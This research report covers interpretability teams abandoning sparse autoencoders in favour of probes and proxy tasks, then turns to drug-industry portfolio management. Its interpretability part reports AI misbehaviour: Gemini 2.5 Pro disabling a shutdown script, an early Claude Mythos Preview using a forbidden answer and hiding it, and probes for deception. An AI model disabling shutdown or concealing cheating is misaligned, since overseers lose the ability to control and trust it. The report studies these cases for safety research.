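The last row suggests that the SAEs lost some of the relevant information when they reconstructed the activation. The team wondered whether the SAEs did worse because they had not been trained on the model's conversations. Further training on chat data closed only about half the gap to the dense probe, and training new SAEs from scratch on chat data worked no better.

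Smith and colleagues had several possible explanations. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE wouldn't isolate it. The SAEs might have missed the right concepts or learned them badly, which better training could fix. Or accidental patterns in the data might have features of their own, so a probe using only a few features could still rely on the wrong ones. The team guessed that several of these were true and, like Redwood's leaders, couldn't easily tell whether the idea was weak or had been carried out poorly.

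### A useful feature for question marks

The SAEs were more useful for finding faults in the data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers checked the data and found that the harmful prompts were all instructions, while the harmless set included questions. A probe could have scored well on those prompts without detecting harm.

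The team cleaned up accidental differences like this before training its final probes. It wasn't sure it would have noticed this one with only linear probes, unless it had read through the data by hand. The SAEs may therefore have contributed to the dense probe's near-perfect score, so the comparison slightly understates their usefulness. Researchers who have no SAE for the model they care about can use one for a smaller model, which can reveal the same fault because the fault is in the data.

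### A test on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues ran a much broader test at about the same time. They collected 113 datasets, each built around a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline had appeared on the front page. To imitate a researcher choosing between tools, they tried five ordinary methods on each dataset, picked whichever did best on a validation set, and used it on new examples. They then repeated the process with SAE probes among the options. With plenty of balanced data, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered average performance.

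The study also covered four harder situations: little training data, very unequal numbers of yes and no answers, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. SAE probes gave no meaningful average benefit in any of them. One feature recognized the phrase "living room" in English almost perfectly, scoring 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the feature didn't respond to the French phrase at all, and its score fell to 0.64.

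These results conflicted with an October 2024 Anthropic report, which found SAE probes slightly better than ordinary ones at detecting biology-related misuse. Anthropic's SAE probes used each feature's strongest response anywhere in the prompt, while Kantamneni and colleagues had looked only at the last word or word piece. When they copied Anthropic's approach on 60 of their datasets, SAE probes did better than ordinary ones 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2%. That fell to 8.7% after they gave the ordinary probes a better way to use the whole prompt. Anthropic's result may still be correct for its own dataset, which Kantamneni and colleagues couldn't get.

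Much the same happened when they looked for faults in data. An SAE feature led them to suspect errors in a well-known grammar dataset, and a panel of three language models disagreed with about 25% of its labels. They later found that an ordinary probe could identify the same kind of error, but the SAE feature was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences.

### Why the team changed course

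Smith and colleagues found their own results disheartening but "not enough to pivot on their own", because they had tried only one task and nobody knew which tasks suited SAEs best. The 113-dataset test and other studies helped persuade them to pivot. Farrell and colleagues had found SAEs less effective than simpler methods at making a model forget knowledge about bioweapons. Wu and colleagues had negative results on steering (changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations). Apollo Research had found that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deception. The few successes with clear comparisons were mostly in narrow settings, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for searching text.

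The shortage of successes concerned the team most. A single failure could mean that the task was unsuitable, but if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not have been so hard to find tasks where they clearly outperformed other methods. This argument is good if people had looked hard enough for such tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues knew of only a few studies showing that SAEs helped with a practical task, and surprisingly few showing that they didn't.

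The outside evidence was also less independent than it seems. Two members of Google DeepMind's team, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, co-authored the 113-dataset study, and a third, Arthur Conmy, co-authored the study on forgetting. The 113-dataset study got its main results from Gemma Scope, so a flaw in those SAEs could have affected both it and the team's own experiment. The researchers reduced this risk by repeating their core results on a Llama model with SAEs that another group had trained. The overlap in authorship is also somewhat reassuring, because people who had built Gemma Scope had good reason to hope it would work.

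The team moved to three other topics: comparing models before and after a change in training, studying models deliberately trained to deceive, and interpreting models that reason at length before answering. It kept using SAEs to explore puzzling behaviour and check datasets. It said it might return to SAE research if it found an important and tractable direction, or if somebody made significant progress on the core problems. These conditions are sensible but vague, and the team didn't say how many people, if any, would keep working on SAEs in the meantime.

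Google DeepMind also thought the field was somewhat over-invested in SAEs. It advised researchers still working on them to stop chasing small improvements in reconstruction and study what was holding SAEs back on practical tasks.

### The team's account of its mistakes

By December 2025 Google DeepMind's team was more critical of itself, writing that it had made "significant tactical errors" in 2024 and could have progressed much faster. It had judged SAEs mainly by how well they reconstructed activations, without knowing how accurate a reconstruction had to be to be useful. In the six months after Anthropic's first SAE paper, it had learned little about whether SAEs could make activations readable.

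The team could probably have run a version of its harmful-intent test in 2024, because the test needed little besides a trained SAE, some labelled prompts and linear probes, which researchers had been using since at least 2016. Still, the team changed course about a year and a half after Anthropic's paper, whereas MIRI took nearly four years to give up its private research. The team was probably faster partly because it had published its SAEs, so outsiders could test them.

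To avoid repeating the mistake, the team now relies on proxy tasks, which are measurable problems on today's models that stand in for a larger goal. For example, Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5's ability to recognize when it is being tested is a proxy for addressing the same problem in much more capable models. A proxy task can also test whether researchers understand a model's behavior. If they think they know why a model is being deceptive, they could predict which small change to its prompt would stop the deception, and then try it.

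Once researchers have a task, the team advises them to try the simplest methods first, such as rewording the prompt or reading the model's chain of thought. It also wants ambitious reverse-engineering to be judged by results on tasks instead of lower reconstruction error. The team takes this approach because it believes that research should produce useful results within about ten years and that long projects go faster when they produce feedback along the way.

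Proxy tasks can mislead too. The team gives the example of a lie detector that only catches a model when it openly plans to lie. The detector could score very well on a benchmark and still miss a model that deceives strategically.

### SAEs with nearly random features

Korznikov and colleagues later showed that the older measurements reveal little about whether an SAE has found the right features. They built artificial activations from 3,200 features they had chosen, so they knew what an SAE should find. Four leading designs each accounted for about 71% of the variation in these activations, but three of them found only 7–9% of the true features, mainly the most common ones. The fourth, TopK, found 43%.

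They then trained SAEs on real activations from Gemma 2 2B. In one version, they gave each feature a random direction and let training change it only slightly. This version scored nearly as well as an ordinary SAE on four standard measures.

| Measure | Ordinary SAE | SAE with nearly random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the rebuilt activation | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well a label predicts when a feature is active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
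| Detecting a concept from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

"Nearly random" slightly overstates the randomness, because each direction could still turn by up to about 37 degrees. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the reconstruction score fell to 0.58 for one design, so learning the directions does matter. But a team that relied on these four measures could easily have believed that its SAEs had found a model's real concepts when they hadn't. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

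### What the team did next

The probes that beat SAEs in the harmful-intent experiment worked better than Smith and colleagues had expected. The researchers thought companies could use probes to monitor models with little compute, as Google later did with Gemini.

By July 2026, according to Shah and Farquhar, the team had also taken up model forensics, investigating whether suspicious behaviour has a malign cause. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script after being told that it would be shut down before it finished a series of maths problems. This looked like self-preservation. The researchers read its chain of thought and concluded, without needing to examine its internals, that it was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they told it that the shutdown took priority, it always complied.

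Google DeepMind continued to supply SAEs to other researchers. It announced Gemma Scope 2, which contains SAEs and related tools for Gemma 3, in the same month that the team published its criticism of its earlier work. There were still reasons to release them. Training a large set of SAEs is expensive, so outsiders benefit a lot from a company doing it once. If an outsider finds a convincing use for SAEs, Google DeepMind will be in a good position to return to the research.

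It is hard to say whether the team would have achieved less if it had stayed with SAEs, because it chose its own new tasks and nobody pursued the old agenda in parallel for comparison. Shah and Farquhar believe the change significantly influenced interpretability research elsewhere. If so, a mistake by this team could affect much of the field, because other groups would have moved away from SAEs for the same reasons.

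### Searching for the unknown

Some researchers drew a narrower conclusion from the negative results. *Position* (2025), a paper in favour of SAEs, argues that the disappointing tests mostly involved concepts researchers had chosen in advance, such as harmful intent. SAEs may be much more useful for finding concepts nobody thought to look for, such as an unexpected source of bias in a model's answers. The question-mark feature is an example, since nobody would have trained a probe for question marks.

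Google DeepMind's team largely agrees. In December it called SAEs a powerful tool for this kind of discovery, and acknowledged that they had helped reveal a model's hidden goal and show that models can tell which people and places they know facts about. But it didn't think this justified the effort the field was putting into them. Two groups can therefore agree about nearly all the evidence and still give SAEs very different shares of their time.

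Anthropic relies on this kind of discovery when it examines a model before release. In April 2026 it reported using SAE features, alongside other tools, to study misbehaviour by Claude Mythos Preview. In one episode, an early version came across an answer it wasn't supposed to see, used it and hid that it had done so. No worrying features were active when the model ran the search that exposed the answer, but features related to cheating became active once the answer appeared. This suggested that the model had found the answer by accident and only then decided to cheat. Preparing a labelled dataset for that question in advance would have been difficult.

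Anthropic's report also shows how hard features can be to interpret. When researchers strongly amplified a feature for unsafe and risky code, the model often refused to continue instead of behaving less safely. They also struggled to use individual features to explain how training had changed the model's behaviour, and sometimes learned more by searching the training data for key phrases.

### Anthropic's replacement for SAEs

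By May 2026 Anthropic was also looking beyond SAEs, though in a different direction. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), its researchers had learned a great deal from SAEs, but someone still had to interpret the complicated output. The new method produces ordinary text (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). One copy of the model describes an activation in words, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

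Subhash Kantamneni, a joint first author of this paper, had also co-led the 113-dataset study, which found that SAEs did poorly on practical tasks. Kantamneni had since joined Anthropic and was working on an alternative to SAEs that might work better.

The new method had some early successes. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 unexpectedly answered an English prompt in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model had inferred the user was really a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in other languages. In a separate test, AI agents tried to discover what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with the new tool did better than those without it, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data. One objection to Anthropic's earlier hidden-goal experiment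 had been that investigators could simply search that data.

However, the descriptions contain false details. For example, a description of a passage about a historical dynasty might name a king whom the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme was usually right and that claims repeated across neighbouring words were more reliable. They also confirmed their main findings by other methods, which seems essential given these errors.

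Anthropic and Google DeepMind both now test interpretability methods on practical problems, and both have found SAEs insufficient, so they disagree less than it first appears. But Anthropic put considerable effort into a new general-purpose method for reading activations, while Google DeepMind's team has concentrated on specific problems and the simplest tools that solve them. Different needs may partly explain the different approaches. A company that wants to know what is wrong with a new model can't always say beforehand what to look for, whereas a team building a filter for harmful prompts knows what it needs to detect.

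### Do proxy tasks drive out curiosity?

Richard Ngo, the commenter who had used Newton and Darwin to argue that nobody can plan the most important discoveries in advance, reacted most strongly to the December post. Ngo considers mechanistic interpretability and agent foundations the only two reliably beneficial areas of AI safety research, so the change of direction in interpretability mattered a lot. Ngo wanted more research that might explain something fundamental about intelligence. The pragmatic version looked more like engineering, and Ngo feared it might drift towards producing evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders.

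Rohin Shah replied that much of the work Ngo called engineering would normally count as science. Shah said that approaches such as monitoring, AI control and amplified oversight could prevent a catastrophe, even if nobody could be sure beforehand that they would work. As head of the wider safety group, Shah was defending the group's own strategy. Ngo later withdrew part of the criticism, expressing regret for calling such work "marginalist" and clarifying that pragmatic interpretability was not a central example of researchers giving up on solving alignment. They still disagreed about how much researchers can achieve without a deeper understanding of intelligence.

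Another commenter asked Ngo whether curiosity had also caused the problem, since it had driven much of the progress in AI. Ngo answered that early AI researchers had been trying to understand thought, but the field put this aside when deep learning offered results that were easier to measure. If that is right, a safety team that switches to measurable tasks could be repeating the mistake. Ngo admitted that it is easy to make history fit this kind of theory.

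David Bau, an interpretability researcher, defended curiosity at a workshop that same month. His *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) compares the state of the field to an upheaval among Venetian glassmakers in the 17th century. *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, a later critique, makes a more practical objection. Under the pragmatic approach, interpretability methods have to compete with simple methods that take less work, so the projects that survive will be the ones that improve a score, which may not be the ones that explain anything. The critique is also sceptical of Anthropic's natural-language tool, because its descriptions may be invented and nobody can trace which part of the activation produced them.

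Google DeepMind's team accepted that it might miss some breakthroughs. It wanted part of the field to keep doing undirected research, but expected there to be too much of it anyway, because many researchers find it more appealing than the alternatives. As a compromise, one commenter suggested letting researchers go ahead without a proxy task if they could explain why a good one was hard to find and why the work was still worth doing. Someone replied that this was reasonable but set a high bar.

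Another worry, raised by a commenter, was that the tasks might be poor guides to future models. Researchers can now sometimes get a model to reveal a secret by writing the first few words of its answer, but a more capable model might recognize the trick. The commenter proposed training current models to expect it and seeing which methods still worked. The reply was that such models are good for testing one specific prediction, but surprises found while exploring them may not carry over to real models.

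The history of SAEs doesn't clearly favour either side. The team spent much of 2024 trying to improve a metric that was a bad guide to what it wanted, so its main mistake was hardly too much curiosity. Proxy tasks are probably better guides, but they can mislead the team in the same way, and it may need people who explore without a target to notice when that happens.

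## What have drug companies and corporate laboratories learned about managing a portfolio?

Google DeepMind's interpretability team made one big change of direction, but a single case can't show how often such changes succeed. Drug companies decide whether to continue or drop a project far more often. GlaxoSmithKline alone had 147 research projects in 2010 and spent over $6 billion on research that year, according to *Portfolio Management in New Drug Development* (2014). Large companies normally register their human trials, and a regulator decides whether to approve the drugs that get far enough, so researchers can count how many of these decisions turned out well.

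### How a candidate becomes a drug

A company starts with a candidate, a compound that has done well enough in the laboratory to be worth trying in people. Phase I is a small trial, typically with fewer than 30 people, that mainly checks whether the candidate is safe. In Phase II, up to a few hundred patients take it, and the company gets its first good evidence of whether it works. Phase III may need thousands of patients. If the results still look good, the company asks a regulator, such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States, for permission to sell the drug.

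A drug takes eight to ten years to get from its first human trial to approval, according to *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025). The success rates below come from an analysis of 835 companies cited in that paper. The costs are averages for large companies, in year-2000 dollars, from a study cited in *Organizational Scope and Investment* (Guedj and Scharfstein, 2004).

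| Stage | Candidates entering, out of 100 | Share that move on | Average cost of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 100 | 64% | $15.2 million |
| Phase II | 64 | 32% | $23.5 million |
| Phase III | 20 | 60% | $86.3 million |
| Regulator's review | 12 | 83% | |
| Approved | 10 | | |

More drug candidates fail in Phase II than in any other phase, largely because many of them don't work. Some that look good in Phase II still fail in Phase III. *Opportunities and challenges of implementing Pharmacogenomics in cancer drug development* reports that among cancer drugs that fail in Phase III, 57% don't work well enough, 22% are dropped for commercial reasons such as the company's bankruptcy, and 17% are unsafe.

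Drug companies have had a lot of practice at choosing projects, but that hasn't made them efficient. *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling* reports that the number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending has fallen about 80-fold over six decades. The industry's methods are worth studying mainly because people have measured some of the results.

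### AstraZeneca's five questions

Between 2005 and 2010 AstraZeneca brought more compounds into late-stage trials than the average company, but a higher share of them failed, according to BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018). One lesson from AstraZeneca's review of its projects from those years was that targets for the number of projects had harmed decisions, because teams paid less attention to understanding the biology (*In Vitro Cancer Models*). In 2011 the company began judging projects by five questions, which it called the 5R framework. The last column of the table is an analogy unrelated to AstraZeneca.

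| Question | For a drug | For a safety agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Right target | Does the thing the drug acts on really drive the disease? | Does the problem under study really lead to serious harm? |
| Right tissue | Does enough of the drug reach the place where it has to act? | Does the method still work inside a full-sized frontier model? |
| Right safety | Are the side effects tolerable? | Could the work make models more dangerous, or better at hiding misbehaviour? |
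| Right patient | Can doctors tell who will benefit? | Which models and uses would it help with? |
| Right commercial potential | Will enough people pay for it? | Will any developer adopt it? |

AstraZeneca added a sixth factor, the right culture, meaning that teams should try to find out the truth about a drug rather than just advance it through development. Under the new approach, the company favoured a smaller portfolio of candidates that it understood better. It later reported that the share of selected candidates that completed Phase III had risen from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016. At 19%, a company needs about 21 candidates to get four successes, compared with 100 at 4%.

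It is much less clear that the five questions caused the improvement. *Six decades of evidence*, a comment on why drugs fail, points out that AstraZeneca also changed its biomarkers, its choice of patients, its safety testing and several other things. The company had a new chief executive, Pascal Soriot, whose strategy included more deals with other firms and more job cuts, according to Pink Sheet's *AstraZeneca, Firing On All Cylinders, Sets Aggressive R&D Goals*. A before-and-after comparison combines the effects of the five questions, these other changes at the company, and any changes across the whole industry.

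The low starting point also makes the result look better. AstraZeneca overhauled its research because its productivity had been below the industry average. Bad luck usually explains part of a bad period, so some recovery was likely under any new system. A drug that finished Phase III in 2013 had probably been in development for years, so AstraZeneca must have chosen many of the later successes before it had the framework. The five questions could still have helped the company decide which of them to continue.

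BioCentury had a different reservation. It noted that the results came from well-established targets and conventional kinds of drug, and thought novel biology would be a more informative test. This matters for a safety organization because most of its agendas resemble novel biology.

Schuhmacher and colleagues provide an imperfect outside check on AstraZeneca's own figures. They counted the active ingredients that 18 leading companies tested in people between 2006 and 2022 and divided the number of new approvals by that total. AstraZeneca was about average over the whole period, with 17 approvals from 129 ingredients, or 13.2%, compared with an average of 14.3% across the companies. This doesn't contradict the company's figures, because Schuhmacher's measure starts at a later stage, ends with approval and includes the bad years.

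Their data also allow a rough comparison between companies that test many candidates early and companies that concentrate on later trials. Five companies, including Novartis and Sanofi, ran more Phase III trials than Phase I trials. Together they had 77 approvals from 532 ingredients, or 14.5%. Eight companies, including Pfizer and AstraZeneca, ran more than 1.5 Phase I trials for every Phase III trial and had 120 approvals from 933 ingredients, or 12.9%. The difference is small, and the companies work on different diseases, so this is at best weak evidence for either approach.

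A success rate can also be the wrong thing to maximize. AbbVie had the lowest rate of the 18 companies, at 8.1%, but it sold Humira, a drug for inflammatory diseases with total sales of nearly $200 billion. Schuhmacher and colleagues counted only a drug's first approval, so approvals for further uses of a drug like Humira didn't raise AbbVie's rate.

AstraZeneca (2025) reported 16 positive Phase III trials in a single year, and the company's *Clinical Trials Appendix* (2026) lists 197 projects in development. These figures don't show whether the success rate is still rising, because they don't include the number of trials that failed.

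### Companies with only one drug

MIRI, which was slow to give up its private research, had little else to turn to. Guedj and Scharfstein studied the same situation among drug companies, using 235 cancer drug candidates that publicly traded companies put into trials between 1990 and 2002. They compared mature companies, which usually had drugs on the market and others in development, with early-stage companies, which had revenues of no more than $30 million and often a single candidate. They also split the early-stage companies by whether they had at least $30 million in cash.

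| | Mature companies | Early-stage, less cash | Early-stage, more cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates in Phase I | 139 | 55 | 41 |
| Reached Phase II within two years | 63 (45%) | 28 (51%) | 31 (76%) |
| Of those, reached Phase III within three more years | 22 (35%) | 7 (25%) | 1 (3%) |
| Share of all starting candidates that reached Phase III | 16% | 13% | 2% |

Together, the early-stage companies moved 61% of their candidates quickly into Phase II, but only 14% of those reached Phase III. Their Phase II results were also worse, with tumours shrinking in an average of 6% of patients, compared with 12% in the mature companies' trials.

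Guedj and Scharfstein attribute this to what the managers stand to lose. Suppose a drug has probability p of succeeding in Phase II, success is worth X, the trial costs I, and the company could get A for the compound by stopping now. The company should continue if pX − I is at least A. But if stopping would cost the managers their jobs or make their expertise useless, they get a private benefit b from continuing, and will do so if pX − I + b is at least A.

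For example, suppose the trial costs $23.5 million, success is worth $200 million, and the compound is worth nothing if the company stops. The company should continue if the chance of success is at least 12%. If continuing is worth $10 million to the managers, they will go ahead with a chance of only 7%. Senior managers at a large company also like running projects, but they have less reason to care which one survives. Having cash makes the problem worse because the managers don't have to persuade an outside investor to pay for the next trial.

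Guedj and Scharfstein tested several other possible explanations. Small companies might accept a lower chance of success because they are pursuing more valuable drugs. But their candidates were no more novel on average, and the few they launched sold less, with first-year sales of $12.7 million compared with $99.7 million for the mature companies' drugs. Differences in estimated market size didn't explain the gap either. Other economists had found a similar pattern and attributed it to experience, since a large company has run many more trials. Over-optimism would also fit the pattern, and Guedj and Scharfstein accept that b could measure it.

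The last row of the table suggests that reluctance to stop only partly explains the early-stage companies' lower success rate in Phase II. A company that drops too few bad drugs after Phase I will have more failures in Phase II, but its good drugs should still get through. If the early-stage companies had started with equally good candidates, about 16% of those candidates would have reached Phase III, as they did at the mature companies. That would have been about 26% of the drugs the early-stage companies took into Phase II. The actual figure was 14%, so reluctance to stop accounts for less than half of the gap between the mature companies' 35% and the early-stage companies' 14%.

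Weaker drugs, less skill or too little money could explain the rest. A company with $30 million can't pay for an average Phase III trial. The group with more cash is also so small that its rate would have been 10% if three of its drugs had reached Phase III instead of one.

It is also hard to know whether the large companies stopped the right drugs. *A Breath of Fresh Air*, a study of more than 3,000 projects, stresses that a company's choice of compounds to test depends on their expected market as well as their technical promise. Large companies can also waste money by using strong divisions to subsidize weak ones. Guedj and Scharfstein acknowledge that much of the research on diversified companies, including earlier work by Scharfstein, has found this pattern.

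The finding about cash may be the most useful one for a single-agenda institute. A large reserve lets the institute do long-term work, but also gives outsiders one less occasion to ask whether that work should continue. A partner won't necessarily raise the question either. Nearly two thirds of the early-stage companies' drug candidates were backed by some kind of alliance, typically with a large drug company that helped pay, but the alliances made very little difference to how readily candidates entered Phase II.

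Guedj and Scharfstein think founders have a stronger incentive to make discoveries when they keep control of what follows from them, so none of this means that the scientists should have joined large companies. Similarly, someone with an unusual safety agenda might never develop it under another organization's director.

### Four proposals from every team

Having many projects doesn't help if the most forceful project leader gets the money. SmithKline Beecham, now part of GlaxoSmithKline, had this problem in the 1990s. Strong-willed leaders competed for resources for projects that only they fully understood, and one manager complained that "Figures can't lie, but liars can figure". Paul Sharpe and Tom Keelin described the company's solution in Harvard Business Review in 1998, and R&D Today, a site for research managers, summarizes their account.

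The company began asking every team for four proposals instead of one: the project as planned, a larger version, a smaller version, and a minimal version that would close the project but keep as much as possible of what the team had learned. Consultants and colleagues then helped compile the same information about every project and estimate a lower and an upper value for each. A panel debated these estimates until everyone was satisfied. A separate internal group chose a portfolio only after that debate, and the panel reviewed the choice without reopening the valuations.

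A hypothetical safety organization with twelve people and two agendas shows what the extra proposals add. In this example, its leaders have already agreed on what each version would be worth.

| Version | People | Value of agenda A | Value of agenda B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Smaller | 3 | 10 | 6 |
| As planned | 6 | 15 | 14 |
| Larger | 9 | 17 | 21 |

If each lead only defends the current plan, both agendas look worthwhile and the total is 29. Moving three people from A to B raises it to 31. A's lead can object that the organization is losing 5 units, but the director can answer that the same people will add 7 on B. HSTalks' *Using decision analysis to optimise R&D investment*, a lecture on the SmithKline Beecham case, describes a similar hypothetical conversation in which a project leader loses $10 million of value and the company gains $15 million elsewhere. The lecturer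 thinks the project leader would find this hard to argue with.

According to *Making R&D Portfolio Management More Effective* (2013), the process added $2.6 billion to the portfolio's expected value and cost several million dollars. R&D Today mentions a projected threefold improvement in return on assets. Both figures are forecasts based on the kind of valuations the company used to choose the portfolio. If ten projects are each worth 100 but the estimates range from 60 to 140, picking the five with the highest estimates will seem to add value even though any five would be worth the same. *Making R&D Portfolio Management More Effective* says it is very difficult to prove that good portfolio management improves a company's results.

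The process probably made the decisions fairer, and people inside the company reportedly accepted it as fair. That acceptance is useful because researchers are more likely to stay after a cut if they think leaders understood their work.

### Paying to find out early

Even with better valuations, a company can't be sure whether a drug works. Eli Lilly set up a small unit called Chorus in 2002 to find out cheaply. Owens, Raddad and colleagues (2015) describe it in *A decade of innovation in pharmaceutical R&D* as operationally independent of the rest of the company. Chorus takes a candidate drug up to proof of concept, the first convincing evidence in patients that it works, and prepares the successful ones for larger trials. Experienced staff design the studies and pay outside firms to run them.

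*Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies* reports that Chorus had about 40 full-time staff for 15 to 17 projects, or roughly two and a half people per project. About three quarters of its budget went to outside costs. GlaxoSmithKline had a similar unit with only six people, according to In Vivo (2009).

Early tests save money by stopping drugs that would otherwise fail in expensive trials. In the table of trial phases, about eight of the 20 candidates that enter Phase III fail there. A company that could identify half of those eight beforehand would avoid four trials and save about $345 million. But an early test can also reject a good drug. If one had rejected Humira, AbbVie would have lost far more than it could have saved on trials.

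*Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies* puts Chorus's productivity at three to ten times that of Lilly's usual approach, and Owens and colleagues also report substantial savings in time and cost. The comparison is hard to interpret because Lilly didn't assign drugs to the two routes at random. The selection may even have worked against Chorus, because *Open innovation and external sources of innovation* says that Lilly thought the unit better suited to drugs with less proven targets and higher technical risks.

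Lilly had an unremarkable success rate in Schuhmacher and colleagues' data, with 12 approvals from 108 ingredients, or 11.1%. This is weak evidence about Chorus, which handled only some of Lilly's drugs. A unit that tries many risky candidates and drops most of them will also lower a company's success rate, even if it saves a lot of money.

Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers do something similar when they test a new direction for two weeks. The main difference is that the researchers who like the idea usually run the test themselves. A safety organization could instead have two or three experienced people test other teams' ideas, let them hire contractors, and judge these testers by how quickly they get a reliable answer. Few outside firms do this work, though AI agents could do some of it where progress is easy to score.

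### Why failing projects survive

An early test helps only if the company acts on the result. Drug companies call stopping projects sooner a "quick-kill" strategy. In *Why is it hard to terminate failing projects in pharmaceutical R&D?*, Peck, Lendrem and colleagues (2015) ask how companies can overcome the barriers to this strategy. The Medicine Maker, introducing an interview with Lendrem, notes that companies sometimes apply to begin human trials despite unpromising data.

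People in the drug industry have long known that companies are slow to end projects. In a talk at Columbia, the Novartis executive Gary Cupit admitted that companies always keep their products going a year too long. Pharmaceutical Executive's *Knowing When to Pull the Plug On Your Experimental Drug* (2004) estimated that a drug in trials cost about $30,000 a day, so the extra year would cost about $11 million.

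AstraZeneca and SmithKline Beecham tried to remove some of the barriers to stopping a project. If a company rewards teams for the number of drugs they advance, a team that stops one loses credit. If only the project's leader understands it, nobody else can make the case for stopping. The managers Guedj and Scharfstein studied had a simpler reason to continue, which was that they had no other drug.

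Having other drugs doesn't entirely solve the problem. In *Excess Commitment in R&D*, Guenzel and Liu (2024) studied more than 10,000 clinical trial projects that American companies started between 1985 and 2019. Companies state in advance when they expect a trial to end, so the researchers could measure how late each one finished. The average phase finished nearly a year late. Guenzel and Liu then looked at whether the company went on to the next phase.

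Companies were less likely to drop a project after a longer delay, even though long delays cost money and are hardly a good sign. They normally stopped 31% of projects at this point, and a delay one standard deviation longer lowered that by about four percentage points. The delays had no measurable connection with the quality of the drug. Guenzel and Liu found an effect of similar size for delays caused by crowding at the hospitals where the trials took place, which should have nothing to do with whether a drug works.

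A shortage of other projects didn't explain this effect. It was twice as strong when the same chief executive had been in charge throughout the phase, and it was also stronger when the executive's wealth depended more on the share price. This fits Staw's disputed finding about personal responsibility. Guenzel and Liu's evidence is in some ways better than Staw's, because it comes from real decisions with a lot of money at stake.

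Because of this extra persistence, companies with delayed projects started fewer new ones, particularly for other diseases. But it also made them more likely to bring a drug to market if it was for a rare disease with few or no treatments. A safety organization should therefore treat a long delay as a reason to review an agenda, but should be slower to stop one that nobody else is pursuing.

### What a safety organization can copy

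SmithKline Beecham's practice of requesting several proposals is the easiest to copy, because it needs no new data and only some of the research leads' time. A lead could write one page on what the agenda would do with half, the same or twice the number of people, and another on how to close it. The closing plan should say who would keep the tools and where the staff would go, because researchers who have another job to go to have less to lose by admitting that the work has failed. An institute with twelve people might ask for two versions instead of four.

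Putting values on the proposals is much harder. A drug company can multiply the chance of success by the sales it expects. Those sales forecasts are shaky, and *Traversing the Valley of Death for nanotechnology-based natural products* mentions that AstraZeneca warned against relying on them too heavily, because the estimate may be wrong by the time the drug goes on sale. But the company can eventually compare its forecast with actual sales, whereas nobody will ever observe how much an agenda lowered the chance of an AI catastrophe.

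Safety leaders can still make lower and upper estimates, as SmithKline Beecham did. If agenda A is worth between 5 and 20 and agenda B between 8 and 25, the leaders can't reliably rank them, and moving people would certainly lose time but might not bring any benefit. They would do better to spend a few weeks on whatever would narrow the ranges most.

A cheap test like Chorus's is useful in AI safety if it predicts the result the organization cares about. Drug researchers have an advantage because they broadly agree on what to measure, such as whether a tumour shrinks. Even so, Guedj and Scharfstein note that a trial doesn't simply succeed or fail, and that reasonable people differ over what it shows. Google DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders on harmful prompts was a bit like a small Phase II trial, in that it was quick and had a clear comparison.

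Safety research, however, has no equivalent of Phase III, in which drug companies can give a promising drug to thousands of patients and compare them with others who didn't get it. Researchers can't yet test an alignment method on a superhuman system. Many drugs pass Phase II and then fail in Phase III, even though both phases test the same drug in people with the same disease. The step from today's models to much stronger ones could easily be larger than the step between those phases. An organization should therefore be more willing to act on a clear failure in a small test than on a success.

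An agenda should be stopped or continued by someone who will keep their job and reputation if it ends. At a large company, that can be the head of safety, provided they didn't invent the agenda. A founder with three agendas may care about one far more than the others, which puts them in much the same position as the manager of a one-drug company. Guenzel and Liu's results suggest bringing in a new person at each major review, even at an organization with plenty of other work.

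Safety organizations will find it hardest to copy the way drug companies learn from their record. Suppose an organization with six independent agendas wanted to know whether a new process had raised its success rate from 4% to 19%, as AstraZeneca reported. The chance of no successes would be 78% at the old rate and still 28% at the new one. Six failures would therefore be only weak evidence that the process hadn't worked, and even weaker evidence if the agendas shared an assumption.

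A drug company with 100 projects could test the new process much better by choosing 50 at random to use it, leaving the others as they were, and comparing the two groups several years later. None of the companies described here seems to have done this, which is why their results are so hard to interpret even though they had enough projects. Safety organizations could try it with small decisions, which they make more often. An organization that gets forty short proposals a year could send a random half to an independent testing team, let the proposers test the rest, and check after two years which group had spent less time on ideas that failed.

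## How have government AI institutes chosen and revised their research?

A government research institute answers to ministers, who may lose office before a research agenda produces results. The UK's AI Security Institute has worked under three prime ministers since it opened in November 2023. Ministers have renamed it once and moved it to a different department once. Its research has changed less than this suggests, and it has added a portfolio of grants to outside researchers.

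### From safety to security

The institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team that assessed the risks of AI. Markson (2023), in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, reported that the institute kept the taskforce's safety research and evaluations. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which housed the institute, took over the taskforce's other job, finding uses for AI in public services. DSIT (2023) gave the institute the mission of minimizing surprise "to the UK and humanity" from unexpected advances in AI.

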